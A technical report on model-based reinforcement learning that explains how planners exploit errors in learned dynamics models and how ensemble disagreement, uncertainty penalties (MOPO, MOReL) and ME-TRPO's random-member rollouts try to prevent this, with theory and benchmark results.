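# Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty penalties as a defence against planners that exploit learned dynamics models

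## Learned dynamics models, planners and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Model-based methods first train a *learned dynamics model*, a function, usually a neural network, that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. A *planner* then searches for behaviour that scores well in the model, which takes far less effort than trying everything on a real machine. But every learned model contains errors, and a search for high scores tends to find plans that score well because of those errors. A common defence is to train several models on the same task (an *ensemble*) and distrust the predictions on which they differ, or to subtract some other estimate of the model's uncertainty from the reward it predicts. This can only work if the estimated uncertainty is high for the plans the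 search selects, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The decision problem

The "half-cheetah", a simulated two-legged runner used in many experiments, has a flat torso with one leg in front and one behind, and moves only in a vertical plane. Its *state* is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, the rates at which these are changing, and the body's forward speed. An *action* is six numbers, one torque per joint. After each action the simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, which here is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort.

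The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets it out, an MDP consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the environment's dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the state s and the action a. "Markov" means that the present state and action carry all the information about the next state that the past could offer. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *return* of a run is its total reward, with later rewards discounted:

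r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Some authors leave out the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps. Either way, the aim is to find the policy or plan with the highest expected return.

### Fitting a model and planning in it

The training data are recorded transitions: the runner was in state s, it applied torques a, and it ended up in state s′. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. The network predicts the change in state rather than the next state itself, because a runner moves only a little in one step and the network then need not learn to reproduce its own input. Adding the predicted change to s gives the predicted next state f(s, a), and training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared error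 over the N recorded transitions:

(1/N) Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

Kurutach and colleagues assumed the reward function was known, so their model only had to predict the motion. In other methods, the network also predicts the reward.

A one-step predictor becomes a simulator when its output is fed back in as its next input. The imagined trajectory this produces is called a *rollout*. A plan's *predicted return* is the total reward along its rollout, and its *true return* is the total reward it earns in the real environment. Errors build up along a rollout because a mistake in the first step changes the state from which the model predicts the second.

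There are two main ways to plan with such a simulator. In *model predictive control*, the planner searches for a good action sequence over a fixed horizon, say the next 30 steps, applies only the first action, observes the real next state, and searches again from there. The simplest search, *random shooting*, draws many action sequences at random, rolls each one out in the model, and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. For the runner, 30 steps of six torques make 180 numbers, and random draws in a space that large seldom contain a good gait. The *cross-entropy method* does better by searching in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of sequences, keeps the small fraction with the highest predicted returns, and moves its sampling distribution towards them. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics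 Models*, used the cross-entropy method inside model predictive control, partly because this kind of planning is simple to build and requires no gradients.

The other way is to train a policy on rollouts, using the learned model in place of the environment. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, in which a program alternates between the real world and a learned model of it as it learns and plans. In the basic modern version that Kurutach and colleagues examine, the program collects data with its current policy, fits the model, improves the policy on rollouts until the predicted return stops rising, and goes back to the real environment for more data.

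This report calls both procedures planners because both search for high predicted return, but model errors affect them differently. Model predictive control starts each search from a state that the environment produced, so its errors can grow over only one planning horizon. A policy may be updated many times against the same model before anyone tests it.

### Model exploitation

Suppose the recorded data show the runner trotting at up to three metres per second, but never with all six joints at full torque at once. The fitted network still predicts an outcome for that action, perhaps a speed of twelve metres per second. A planner that ranks thousands of action sequences by predicted return will then choose full torque, and in the real simulator the runner flips onto its back. This is *model exploitation*, in which the planner chooses a plan whose predicted return is high because the model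 is wrong about it. If the model instead underrates a good plan, the damage is less visible because the planner passes the plan over.

Kurutach and colleagues argue that the standard cures for overfitting, such as regularization and cross-validation, are not enough here. Those methods help a model predict new examples from the same distribution as its training data, but planning moves the search towards states and actions where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. A runner model can therefore predict held-out trotting data accurately and still be badly wrong about full torque. Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping the policy's training early, based on its performance from a separate set of starting states. This helped only in part, because the check used the same learned model, which tends to repeat its mistakes. They report that plain model-based learning could work well on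 low-dimensional tasks with simple dynamics, but that its performance was highly unstable on harder control tasks.

New data partly correct the model's errors. If the runner tries full torque and falls, the fall enters the dataset, and the next model will predict it. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed dataset without further contact with the environment, so it can't correct errors this way. A planner that exploits an error offline will keep exploiting it until someone deploys the policy.

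Roboticists encountered the problem long before deep networks. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, usually dated 1997, Schneider simulated a cart that had to move quickly along a track while balancing a pole. He fitted a model to 50 data points from a cautious controller and computed the best policy assuming the model was correct. The policy was safe when the cart started 12 units from its goal but crashed when it started farther away. Schneider attributed the crashes to the model's best path running far from the pole angles and angular velocities in the data.

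Schneider then used a model whose predictions were probability distributions, broad where data were few, and planned for the lowest average cost. From a distance of 17 units, where the first method had failed, the cart now reached its goal in three successive trials without dropping the pole, and the cost fell from 12,393 to 6,270 as more data were collected. The planner was cautious because Schneider assigned a cost of one million to dropping the pole or leaving the region he had mapped, and a broad prediction gave these outcomes some probability. Averaging over uncertainty would have produced much less caution in a task where unexpected outcomes added little to the cost, which is one reason why later methods subtract an explicit penalty. Schneider also pointed out that his calculation wrongly treated the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although errors at neighbouring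 points of a smooth path are highly correlated.

Atkeson's *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997) gives the clearest early statement of how planners exploit learned models. It describes a hydraulic arm that had to swing a pendulum upright after watching a person do it. Copying the person's hand movement did not get the pendulum even halfway up. Atkeson attributed his trouble in planning with learned models to the fact that "planners amplify modeling error". They take advantage of any error that makes a planned trajectory look better, so planning becomes a search for such errors. He therefore let the planned trajectory depart from the model's predictions, but added a penalty for doing so, and the arm succeeded on its third trial. When he set the penalty to zero, the model had no influence and learning failed, and when he set it too high, planning failed. Between 100 and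 100,000, the exact value made little difference.

The older literature calls all this *model bias*. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) define the term as the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. They cite Schneider, whose paper does not contain the phrase, and Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997), among others. Model bias overlaps with model exploitation but is not the same. Model bias, so defined, means trusting one model too much, and it would distort even the evaluation of a single fixed policy. Exploitation also requires a search, and it can get worse as the search improves.

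Deisenroth and Rasmussen illustrate model bias with a few data points and several curves that all pass through them. A model that commits to one curve makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the points, but makes them "with full confidence". Their method keeps a probability distribution over all plausible curves and carries that uncertainty through planning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

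Most of the later methods rely on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which more data would not remove. After ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, we know the chance of heads very precisely but still cannot predict the next toss. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to lack of data. For example, we don't know what furniture is in a locked room we have never entered, but one look inside would tell us.

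A planner should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. A good model can correctly predict the average return of a plan that depends on coin tosses, but the predicted return of a plan that leads through the locked room may be wrong. A penalty aimed at model exploitation should therefore increase with epistemic uncertainty. If it increases with aleatoric uncertainty, it drives the planner away from places that are noisy but well understood. The runner's simulator is deterministic, so nearly all of a model's error comes from missing data or from the limits of the network and its training.

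A single network can estimate the aleatoric part. A *probabilistic* network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number it predicts, and training minimizes, over the recorded transitions, the sum of

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second, and they balance when σ² equals the typical squared error at that input. On the training data, this *learned variance* comes to match the spread of the outcomes. The sum includes no transitions away from the data, so it doesn't constrain the variance there. Chua and colleagues note that the variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, an under-appreciated detail that can disrupt planning. In the full-torque example, the network may predict a speed of twelve with a very small variance.

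Ensembles are the usual means of estimating the epistemic part. Kurutach and colleagues trained several networks on the same transitions, with different initial weights and a different order of examples. Chua and colleagues also gave each network its own *bootstrap* sample, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N recorded ones, so that each network sees about 63% of the distinct transitions. When the members are probabilistic networks, a form that Chua and colleagues take from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) and that others call a *deep ensemble*, the variance of the combined prediction splits exactly in two:

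total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is *ensemble disagreement*, and it stands in for epistemic uncertainty.

In an invented example of how this should work, five networks predict the runner's speed after an ordinary trotting step as 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 metres per second, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. For the full-torque action they predict 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. A planner that subtracts a large enough multiple of the standard deviation should therefore choose trotting.

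Near the data, the members agree because training fits them all to the same recorded outcomes. Away from the data, where training leaves the predictions undetermined, they depend on the random initial weights, the order of examples and the resampling. These differ between members, so the predictions may diverge. But the members share an architecture, a training procedure and most of the data. If the recordings show speed rising steadily with torque, all five networks may continue the same line and predict 11.9, 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1. The disagreement is again 0.06, as small as it was for trotting, and the runner still lands on its back. This is a *shared error*, which the bootstrap does not prevent because resampling cannot supply transitions that were never recorded. The training objective does not prevent it either, since it has no term that pushes the members apart where data are absent.

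The Gaussian process, the kind of model used in PILCO, does have something like that term. It starts with a fixed prior variance at every input and subtracts an amount that depends on how similar the input is to recorded ones. Far from all the data, the subtraction shrinks towards zero and the full prior variance remains. This safeguard is built into the model, though it depends on how well the model measures similarity. Researchers gave it up for practical reasons. Chua and colleagues explain that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions, and that their usual smoothness assumptions are a poor fit for abrupt dynamics, such as those of a foot striking the ground. Neural networks tend to disagree away from the data, but their construction doesn't guarantee it, so the disagreement has to be measured.

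### The test beds

Most of the measurements come from a few locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. The tasks reward forward movement. Kurutach and colleagues used six of them: Swimmer, Snake, Hopper (a single leg), Half Cheetah, Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. Walker2d, an upright two-legged figure, is also common. Model exploitation is easy to study in these tasks because anyone can replay a plan in the true simulator and compare its predicted return with its true return.

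The common benchmark for offline learning is D4RL, a public collection of fixed datasets from 2020. Its locomotion part covers Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with several datasets for each body. The *random* dataset comes from an untrained policy and the *medium* dataset from a partly trained one. *Medium-replay*, which early papers call *mixed*, holds everything recorded while that partly trained policy was still learning. *Medium-expert* combines medium data with data from a fully trained policy. The datasets differ in *data support*, the region of states and actions that they cover. For example, medium data repeat one way of running, while medium-replay data also include many clumsier ways from earlier in training.

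D4RL reports returns on a common scale:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert policy's return − random policy's return)

A score of 0 means a policy performs as well as random actions, and 100 means it performs as well as the benchmark's expert policy. Policies can score below 0 or above 100.

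## Theory: what an uncertainty penalty guarantees, and on what condition

Two groups working at the same time proved the main theorems for this defence, both in offline reinforcement learning. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward, while *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends a rollout when it reaches states and actions where the model is uncertain. Both papers prove that the policy a planner finds cannot perform much worse in the real environment than the model predicts. The proofs require a bound on the model's error at each state and action, and neither group could prove such a bound for a neural network.

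### How one-step errors become an error in the return

Yu and colleagues start from an exact formula for the gap between predicted and true return. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π and η_model(π) its predicted return, and suppose the reward function is known, so only the predicted motion can be wrong. Let W_j be the expected return of a run that spends its first j steps in the learned model and the rest in the real environment. With j = 0 the whole run is real, so W_0 = η(π). As j grows without limit, W_j approaches η_model(π). The gap η_model(π) − η(π) is therefore the sum of the differences W_{j+1} − W_j over all j ≥ 0.

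The runs behind W_j and W_{j+1} both reach the state s_j through the model, both take the action a_j there, and both continue in the real environment from s_{j+1} onward. They differ only in whether the model or the environment produces s_{j+1}. Let V(s), the *value* of a state, be the true return that π would earn starting from s, and let

G(s, a) = average of V(s′) over the model's next states − average of V(s′) over the real next states

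Then W_{j+1} − W_j is the average of γ^(j+1) G(s_j, a_j). Adding up these differences gives the *telescoping lemma*, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Luo and colleagues:

η_model(π) − η(π) = Σ γ^(t+1) E_model[G(s_t, a_t)]

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and E_model is an average over rollouts of π in the learned model.

In this formula, an error matters only to the extent that it changes the value of the next state. If the model misplaces the runner's front foot by a centimetre and this makes no difference to how the runner moves afterwards, G is zero. If the model predicts a sprint after full torque but the runner actually ends up on its back, G is the difference in value between those two states. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, but a planner that maximizes η_model(π) favours policies whose errors are large and positive, which is model exploitation.

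Nobody can compute G offline, because V depends on the real environment. Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with an upper bound, built from a distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. One option is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, then V lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), and

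|G(s, a)| ≤ (2r_max / (1 − γ)) × total variation distance

(Yu and colleagues print this without the 2. Their definition of the distance requires it, and the corresponding constants in *MOReL* include it.)

The alternative is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the model and the environment are both deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, |G| is at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

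Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because bounded rewards are a mild assumption, while L is generally impossible to verify. But total variation is a poor measure of error for the simulated runner. The simulator is deterministic, so a prediction that puts one joint a thousandth of a degree off does not overlap with the truth at all, and its distance is 1, the same as for a prediction that the runner flies into the air. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes these cases, but the bound then depends on L, which is very large wherever a slight change in tilt decides whether a body stays upright.

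### The penalized return and MOPO's theorem

Let u(s, a) be an estimate of the model's error in the chosen distance, and let c be the constant that multiplies that distance in the bound on G. Yu and colleagues call u an *admissible error estimator* if it is at least as large as the true distance at every state and action. They set λ = γc and give the planner the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Let ε_u(π) be the discounted total of u along rollouts of the policy π in the model. The *penalized return* is η_pen(π) = η_model(π) − λε_u(π). The telescoping lemma shows that the predicted and true returns of π differ by at most λε_u(π), so the penalized return never exceeds the true return.

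Suppose that the planner finds the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return. For any other policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π) = η_model(π) − λε_u(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The first inequality holds because the penalized return is at most the true return, and the second because π̂ maximizes the penalized return. The last holds because the model's estimate of π's return can be too low by at most λε_u(π). This is true for every policy π, so the true return of the learned policy is at least the highest value of η(π) − 2λε_u(π) over all policies, which is the main theorem of *MOPO*.

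The bound allows comparison with any policy. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε_u, because the model was trained on the situations that policy visits, so π̂ should do about as well or better. The optimal policy may have a large ε_u, in which case the bound guarantees little. Yu and colleagues stress that the planner may leave the data support when the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

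Under this theorem, a stronger search does no harm. The proof assumes a perfect optimizer, and the penalized return underestimates the true return for every policy, including whichever one the search selects. A low average error on held-out data does not provide this protection.

However, the constants are large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total variation version gives λ = 198. A model error of 1% then incurs a penalty of 1.98 per step, nearly the whole distance between the worst reward and the best. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that a classic bound of this kind is quite loose and becomes vacuous at discount factors researchers often use, and they derive the tightest possible version. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 10% at every step, the argument above allows a gap of 990 between predicted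 and true return, though no return can exceed 100. The tight version allows a gap of about 91, which is below that maximum but still covers most of the range of possible returns.

Yu and colleagues tune λ in their experiments rather than using its theoretical value. For u, they use the networks' learned variance, an estimator they say "lacks theoretical guarantees". Their theorem therefore applies to an idealized version of the method they tested.

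### How an underestimate defeats the penalty

Suppose a planner must choose between two paths. The known path has a predicted and true return of 10. The unknown path has a predicted return of 15 but a true return of 2. If the total penalties are 0.5 for the known path and 3 for the unknown path, the penalty is six times larger where the model is wrong. But the penalized returns are 9.5 and 12, so the planner still takes the unknown path and earns 2.

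Any penalty above 5.5 on the unknown path would have led the planner to the right choice, but an upper bound on the error would have to be at least 13, the difference between the predicted return of 15 and the true return of 2. With a penalty of 6, the unknown path scores 9, still far above its true return, but the planner rejects it because the known path scores 9.5. Admissibility is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because a planner only needs penalties that rank some good path above all the bad ones.

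Tuning λ can sometimes achieve this. If we multiply both penalties by 3, the known path scores 8.5 and the unknown path 6. This works because u is larger on the unknown path. If u were 0.5 on both, as it might be if the ensemble members shared an error, the unknown path would stay 5 ahead at every λ.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) gives a more general variant of the theorem, which assumes only that the model's error is at most a constant times u, plus a remainder. A larger λ can compensate for the constant, so the guarantee still holds if the estimator is too small by the same factor everywhere. The remainder stays in the bound, multiplied by γc/(1 − γ), which is 99c when γ = 0.99. An error shared by all the ensemble members falls almost entirely into this remainder, because u is close to zero where they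 share it.

The risk of choosing a bad path also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown paths, each with a predicted return of 15 and a true return of 2, and that each independently has a 99% chance of a penalty above 5.5. The uncertainty estimator would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen paths. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets too small a penalty is more than 99.99%, and a planner that examines them all will choose such a path.

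A penalty that is too large can also make the planner do worse. If the unknown path had truly returned 14, a penalty of 6 would have reduced the planner's return by 4. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that pessimistic methods avoid regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high.

### Where a valid bound could come from

When there are finitely many states and actions, a valid error bound can be computed by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset. If a pair appears n times, the error in its estimated transition probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and standard probability inequalities give a bound on that error that holds with high probability. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) builds a general theory on such bounds. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*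 (2021) restates the theory's condition, which is that, with probability above 1 − ξ, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at all state-action pairs simultaneously. The learned policy's return then falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the penalty added up along the optimal policy's path, the same factor of two as in *MOPO*.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* divides the loss of an offline method into three parts. The first is ordinary optimization error. The second, "spurious correlation", arises because the planner uses the same data to estimate returns and to choose among them. Suppose one slot machine paid out on its only recorded play and another paid out on 600 of 1,000. A planner that goes by the averages picks the first, and a penalty for small samples prevents this. The third part, "intrinsic uncertainty", arises when the data do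 not cover the optimal policy's path, and no method can remove it.

Counting does not work for the runner, because its 17-number state almost never recurs exactly. An alternative is to put an error bar on each policy's return and choose the policy whose bar has the highest lower end, but this is hard to do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the width of the bar depends on how well the data cover the states the policy would visit, which depends on the unknown dynamics. The text then obtains the guarantee without needing the coverage to be known, but the bound it starts from assumes Bellman completeness, a condition on the class of functions used for fitting. That bound does not certify the error of an arbitrary neural network at a single state and action.

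If every return lies in an interval of length V_max, a mistake about the future can change the predicted return by at most V_max. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to make a penalty valid everywhere, provided that an uncertainty estimate bounds the error inside a region judged safe. The penalty is a multiple of that estimate inside the region and V_max outside it. A shared error inside the region would still break the guarantee.

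*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates the penalty to a *robust MDP*, in which the planner prepares for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. In practice, an ensemble is used as that set. On this reading, the guarantee depends on whether the set contains the real environment, which it may not if all the ensemble members share an error.

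### MOReL's pessimistic MDP

Kidambi and colleagues replace the graded penalty with a prohibition. Their *unknown state-action detector* labels a pair (s, a) "known" if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is guaranteed to be at most α. It labels every other pair "unknown", including those where the model is accurate but its accuracy can't be guaranteed.

They then build a *pessimistic MDP*. It follows the learned model at known pairs, but every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the planner can never leave and where the reward is −κ at every step. For the theorem, κ equals R_max, the largest possible absolute value of a reward, so staying in HALT is as bad as the worst possible future in the real environment.

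Let η_pess(π) be a policy's return in this altered problem. If the distribution of starting states is known, the two inequalities of their Theorem 1 are

η_pess(π) ≤ η(π) + 2γR_max α / (1 − γ)²

η_pess(π) ≥ η(π) − 2γR_max α / (1 − γ)² − (2R_max / (1 − γ)) E[γ^T]

If the planner has to estimate the starting distribution from data, both inequalities gain another term for the error in that estimate. T is the *hitting time*, the number of steps before π first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. If π never reaches one, T is infinite and γ^T is zero.

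The first inequality protects against exploitation by limiting how far a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its true return. It contains no term for unknown pairs because a policy never receives more reward in HALT than it would in reality. The second inequality bounds the return lost to pessimism. A policy that reaches an unknown pair may lose all the reward it would have received from then on, but the loss matters less the later it happens. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the last term is about 181 if the policy reaches an unknown pair after 10 steps, but only 1.3 after 500.

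Together, the inequalities imply that the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most the planner's optimization error, plus 4γR_max α/(1 − γ)², plus the hitting-time term for the optimal policy. Kidambi and colleagues show that the model-error terms shrink to zero as the dataset grows, and that the learned policy then does at least as well as the one that collected the data, if the planner optimizes perfectly. The hitting-time term remains, because more data from the same policy need not include what the optimal policy would encounter.

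A smaller α shrinks the error term in each inequality, but fewer pairs then count as known, so a policy reaches HALT sooner. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100 and the error term is 19,800α. If α is above about 0.01, the error term exceeds the whole range of returns and the first inequality holds trivially.

Yu and colleagues note that MOPO's graded penalty in principle allows a planner to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's HALT state forbids. But both methods can fail when a prediction is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. In their implementation of MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues label a state-action pair known when an ensemble's disagreement is below a threshold. The five networks that all predict about 12 metres per second for full torque would meet that condition, and the planner would treat the prediction as certain.

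### Poor coverage and the pull towards the data

The hitting-time term applies to other offline learning methods as well as MOReL. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with a corridor of states in which the only reward is at the far end. Most runs start at that end, and a few start in state 1, at the other end. The dataset shows how to move between states 1 and 2 and how to collect the reward in the last state. It does not show which of three actions leads onward from state 2 or from the states after it, so a learner can only guess. With γ = 0.99, the corridor has about 47 states, and the optimal policy crosses it in 46 steps. A policy learned from the data needs at least 10,000 steps on average, by which time discounting has made the reward negligible.

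The loss on this task matches MOReL's upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so in the worst case no offline method can do much better. (Some constants in the proof need repair. Its last step, for example, works for γ above about 0.989, not from 0.95 as stated. The order of magnitude is unaffected.)

Where coverage is good, pessimism can produce good behaviour for a reason that has little to do with accurate error estimates. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that sufficiently pessimistic methods approximately solve a constrained problem, which is to maximize the reward in the data while staying within the data support in the long run. They count MOPO and MOReL among these methods. (They call the property behind their proof "admissibility", but it is not the condition on u that Yu and colleagues give that name.)

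A policy can perform well just by staying within the data if the data show mostly sensible behaviour. In one example from Li and colleagues, a program must cross a grid to reach a key without touching lava. All recorded runs that touched lava ended early, so a policy that stays within the recorded states for as long as possible goes to the key, even when every reward in the dataset is zero or has the wrong sign. They found similar robustness to wrong rewards in five offline methods on many benchmark datasets, though MOPO and MOReL were not among the five. A high benchmark score for a penalized planner is weak evidence that its penalty tracks the model's errors, because the penalty may only have kept the planner near good data.

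### Whether any imperfect model is safe from exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) is a theoretical paper on when exploitation can be avoided. It uses "world model" for any approximate transition model. Two transition models are *exploitable*, relative to a reward function and a set of policies, if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ under one model and a lower return under the other. They are *equivalent* if the policies in the set have the same ranking by return under both models. A model is *trivial* if every policy has the same return under it.

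The paper assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. It also assumes that the policy set contains an open set, which means some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. Under these assumptions, every pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. Except in trivial cases, a learned model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking must therefore put at least two policies in reverse order.

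The proof uses the gradient of a policy's return, which exists because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of the two returns point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the two models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the gradients point the same way everywhere, the two models rank all policies alike. The result still holds when we consider only policies whose return is close to the best. It can fail for a finite set of policies. The paper gives a task with three policies that every transition model ranks identically, because one always earns the full reward and another never earns any.

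This definition involves no planner. The reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and no search need ever compare the two policies. The paper acknowledges this and introduces *ε-exploitability*, which requires that both models prefer their favourite by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest total variation error of δ, this is impossible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

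H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With an error of 1% and a tolerance of ε = 1 (the reward for one perfect step), the safe horizon is 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, would require an error of about 0.01%. The bound is tight in the worst case, but particular models may be safe for much longer.

The theorem about transition models compares two models under the same reward, so it does not directly cover an uncertainty penalty, which changes the reward. But the theorem rests on a result about the returns of any two decision problems, and r − λu is an ordinary reward function as long as u depends only on the state and action. If every state is also reachable in the learned model, this result applies to MOPO's penalized return. Unless that return ranks all policies exactly as the true return does, it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if u is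 admissible.

MOReL's pessimistic MDP violates the reachability assumption, because some states may be reachable only through unknown state-action pairs. If the policy's behaviour in those states affects the true return, the gradient argument still produces two policies that the true and pessimistic returns rank in opposite orders, because that behaviour has no effect on the pessimistic return.

None of this contradicts the 2020 guarantees. Suppose the known path again has a true return of 10 and a penalized return of 9.5, while a less familiar path has a predicted and true return of 11 and a penalty of 4. The penalized return ranks them in the wrong order, 9.5 against 7, but the planner loses only 1 point of true return. The inequalities in *MOPO* imply that if π is truly better than π′ but has the lower penalized return, the true difference between them is at most 2λε_u(π). An admissible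 penalty can still rank policies in the wrong order, but it limits how much return the planner loses as a result. Without admissibility there is no such limit, and in the original two-path example the planner lost 8 of the 10 points it could have had.

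## Online experiments: training and planning over several models at once

ME-TRPO and PETS, both from 2018, generate rollouts from an ensemble of models, try the resulting behaviour in the real environment, add the observed transitions to the dataset, and retrain every member. If the planner has exploited a model error, the error usually shows up in the new data. Neither method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty or forbids uncertain states, and neither relies on the error bound that the 2020 theorems require, which nobody can prove for a neural network.

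This makes the results harder to interpret, because a good final score may come from the ensemble, the fresh data, or both. The most informative experiments are therefore *ablations*, in which the researchers remove or replace one component and leave the rest unchanged.

### ME-TRPO: a random member at every imagined step

Kurutach and colleagues proposed ME-TRPO (model-ensemble trust-region policy optimization) to fix the unstable learning they had seen with a single model. It trains K networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, its own initial weights and its own order of training examples. In each round, the current policy collects 3,000 steps of real data (6,000 for Humanoid), the networks train on all the data collected so far, and the policy then trains on rollouts generated by the networks.

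At every step of a rollout, the program picks one ensemble member at random and uses its prediction as the next state. With five members and a rollout of 100 steps, each member predicts about 20 steps, in an unpredictable order. The random choice matters only where the members disagree. There, the runner's predicted motion becomes erratic, and a gait that relies on one network's error benefits from that error only about a fifth of the time.

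The policy updates use *trust region policy optimization*, or TRPO, an existing method from 2015. The policy here is a probability distribution over torques, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each joint. From a batch of 50,000 imagined steps, TRPO estimates which change to the policy would most increase the predicted return, subject to a limit on how much the policy's behaviour may change. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action distributions, averaged over the states in the batch:

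average over s of KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | s)) ≤ 0.01

If σ stays the same, the divergence for one joint is (Δμ)² / 2σ², so an update that changes a single torque can typically move its mean by about 0.14 standard deviations. The limit exists because the batch came from the old policy and provides little information about policies that act very differently. But it applies to each update separately, so a hundred updates in the same direction can move the mean by 14 standard deviations. The limit therefore slows a policy's approach to a model error but doesn't prevent it.

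Kurutach and colleagues found that differentiating the predicted return through the whole rollout was much less stable than using TRPO. The calculation multiplies one derivative per step, and over 100 steps the product tends to explode or vanish. It also relies on the learned model's derivatives, though training only fits the model's outputs. Even with a single model, TRPO learned better policies than this method, so part of ME-TRPO's advantage over the basic recipe comes from the optimizer and not from the ensemble.

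The ensemble also determines when policy training stops. After every five updates, the program estimates the returns of the new and old policies in each member. Training continues as long as more than 70% of the members predict an improvement, which means at least four in an ensemble of five. Otherwise, the program allows up to 25 more updates in case the policy recovers, then collects more data from the real environment.

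### What the ensemble changed

Kurutach and colleagues show model exploitation directly in a run on Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through a fluid. They replaced the ensemble with a single model and kept the rest of their method. In each round, the predicted return rose during policy training while the true return fell. Both returns are for the same policies, so the gap between them is the model's error on the behaviour that the search was selecting. This run also used the trust region, so keeping policy updates small was not enough to prevent exploitation.

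They then compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. True performance improved with each increase, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant. Kurutach and colleagues attribute this to the more complex dynamics of those bodies, which give a policy more room to exploit a single model. The improvement requires a lot of computation, and most of the computing time went to training the ensemble. On one graphics processor, a full run took about 10 hours for Swimmer and four and a half days for Ant.

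The most useful ablation kept five trained models and changed only how rollouts used them. Drawing one of the models anew at each step was the most robust across tasks. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and on Half Cheetah the return declined in later rounds.

An average of five networks is still a single deterministic function, so a planner can search it for errors, even though it usually predicts better than one network. Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose that after a violent kick, two members predict that the torso pitches 60 degrees forward, two predict 60 degrees backward, and one predicts that it stays level. The mean and median are both level, so a policy trained on either would learn that the kick is safe. If the policy were trained on randomly chosen members instead, the runner would pitch over four times out of five.

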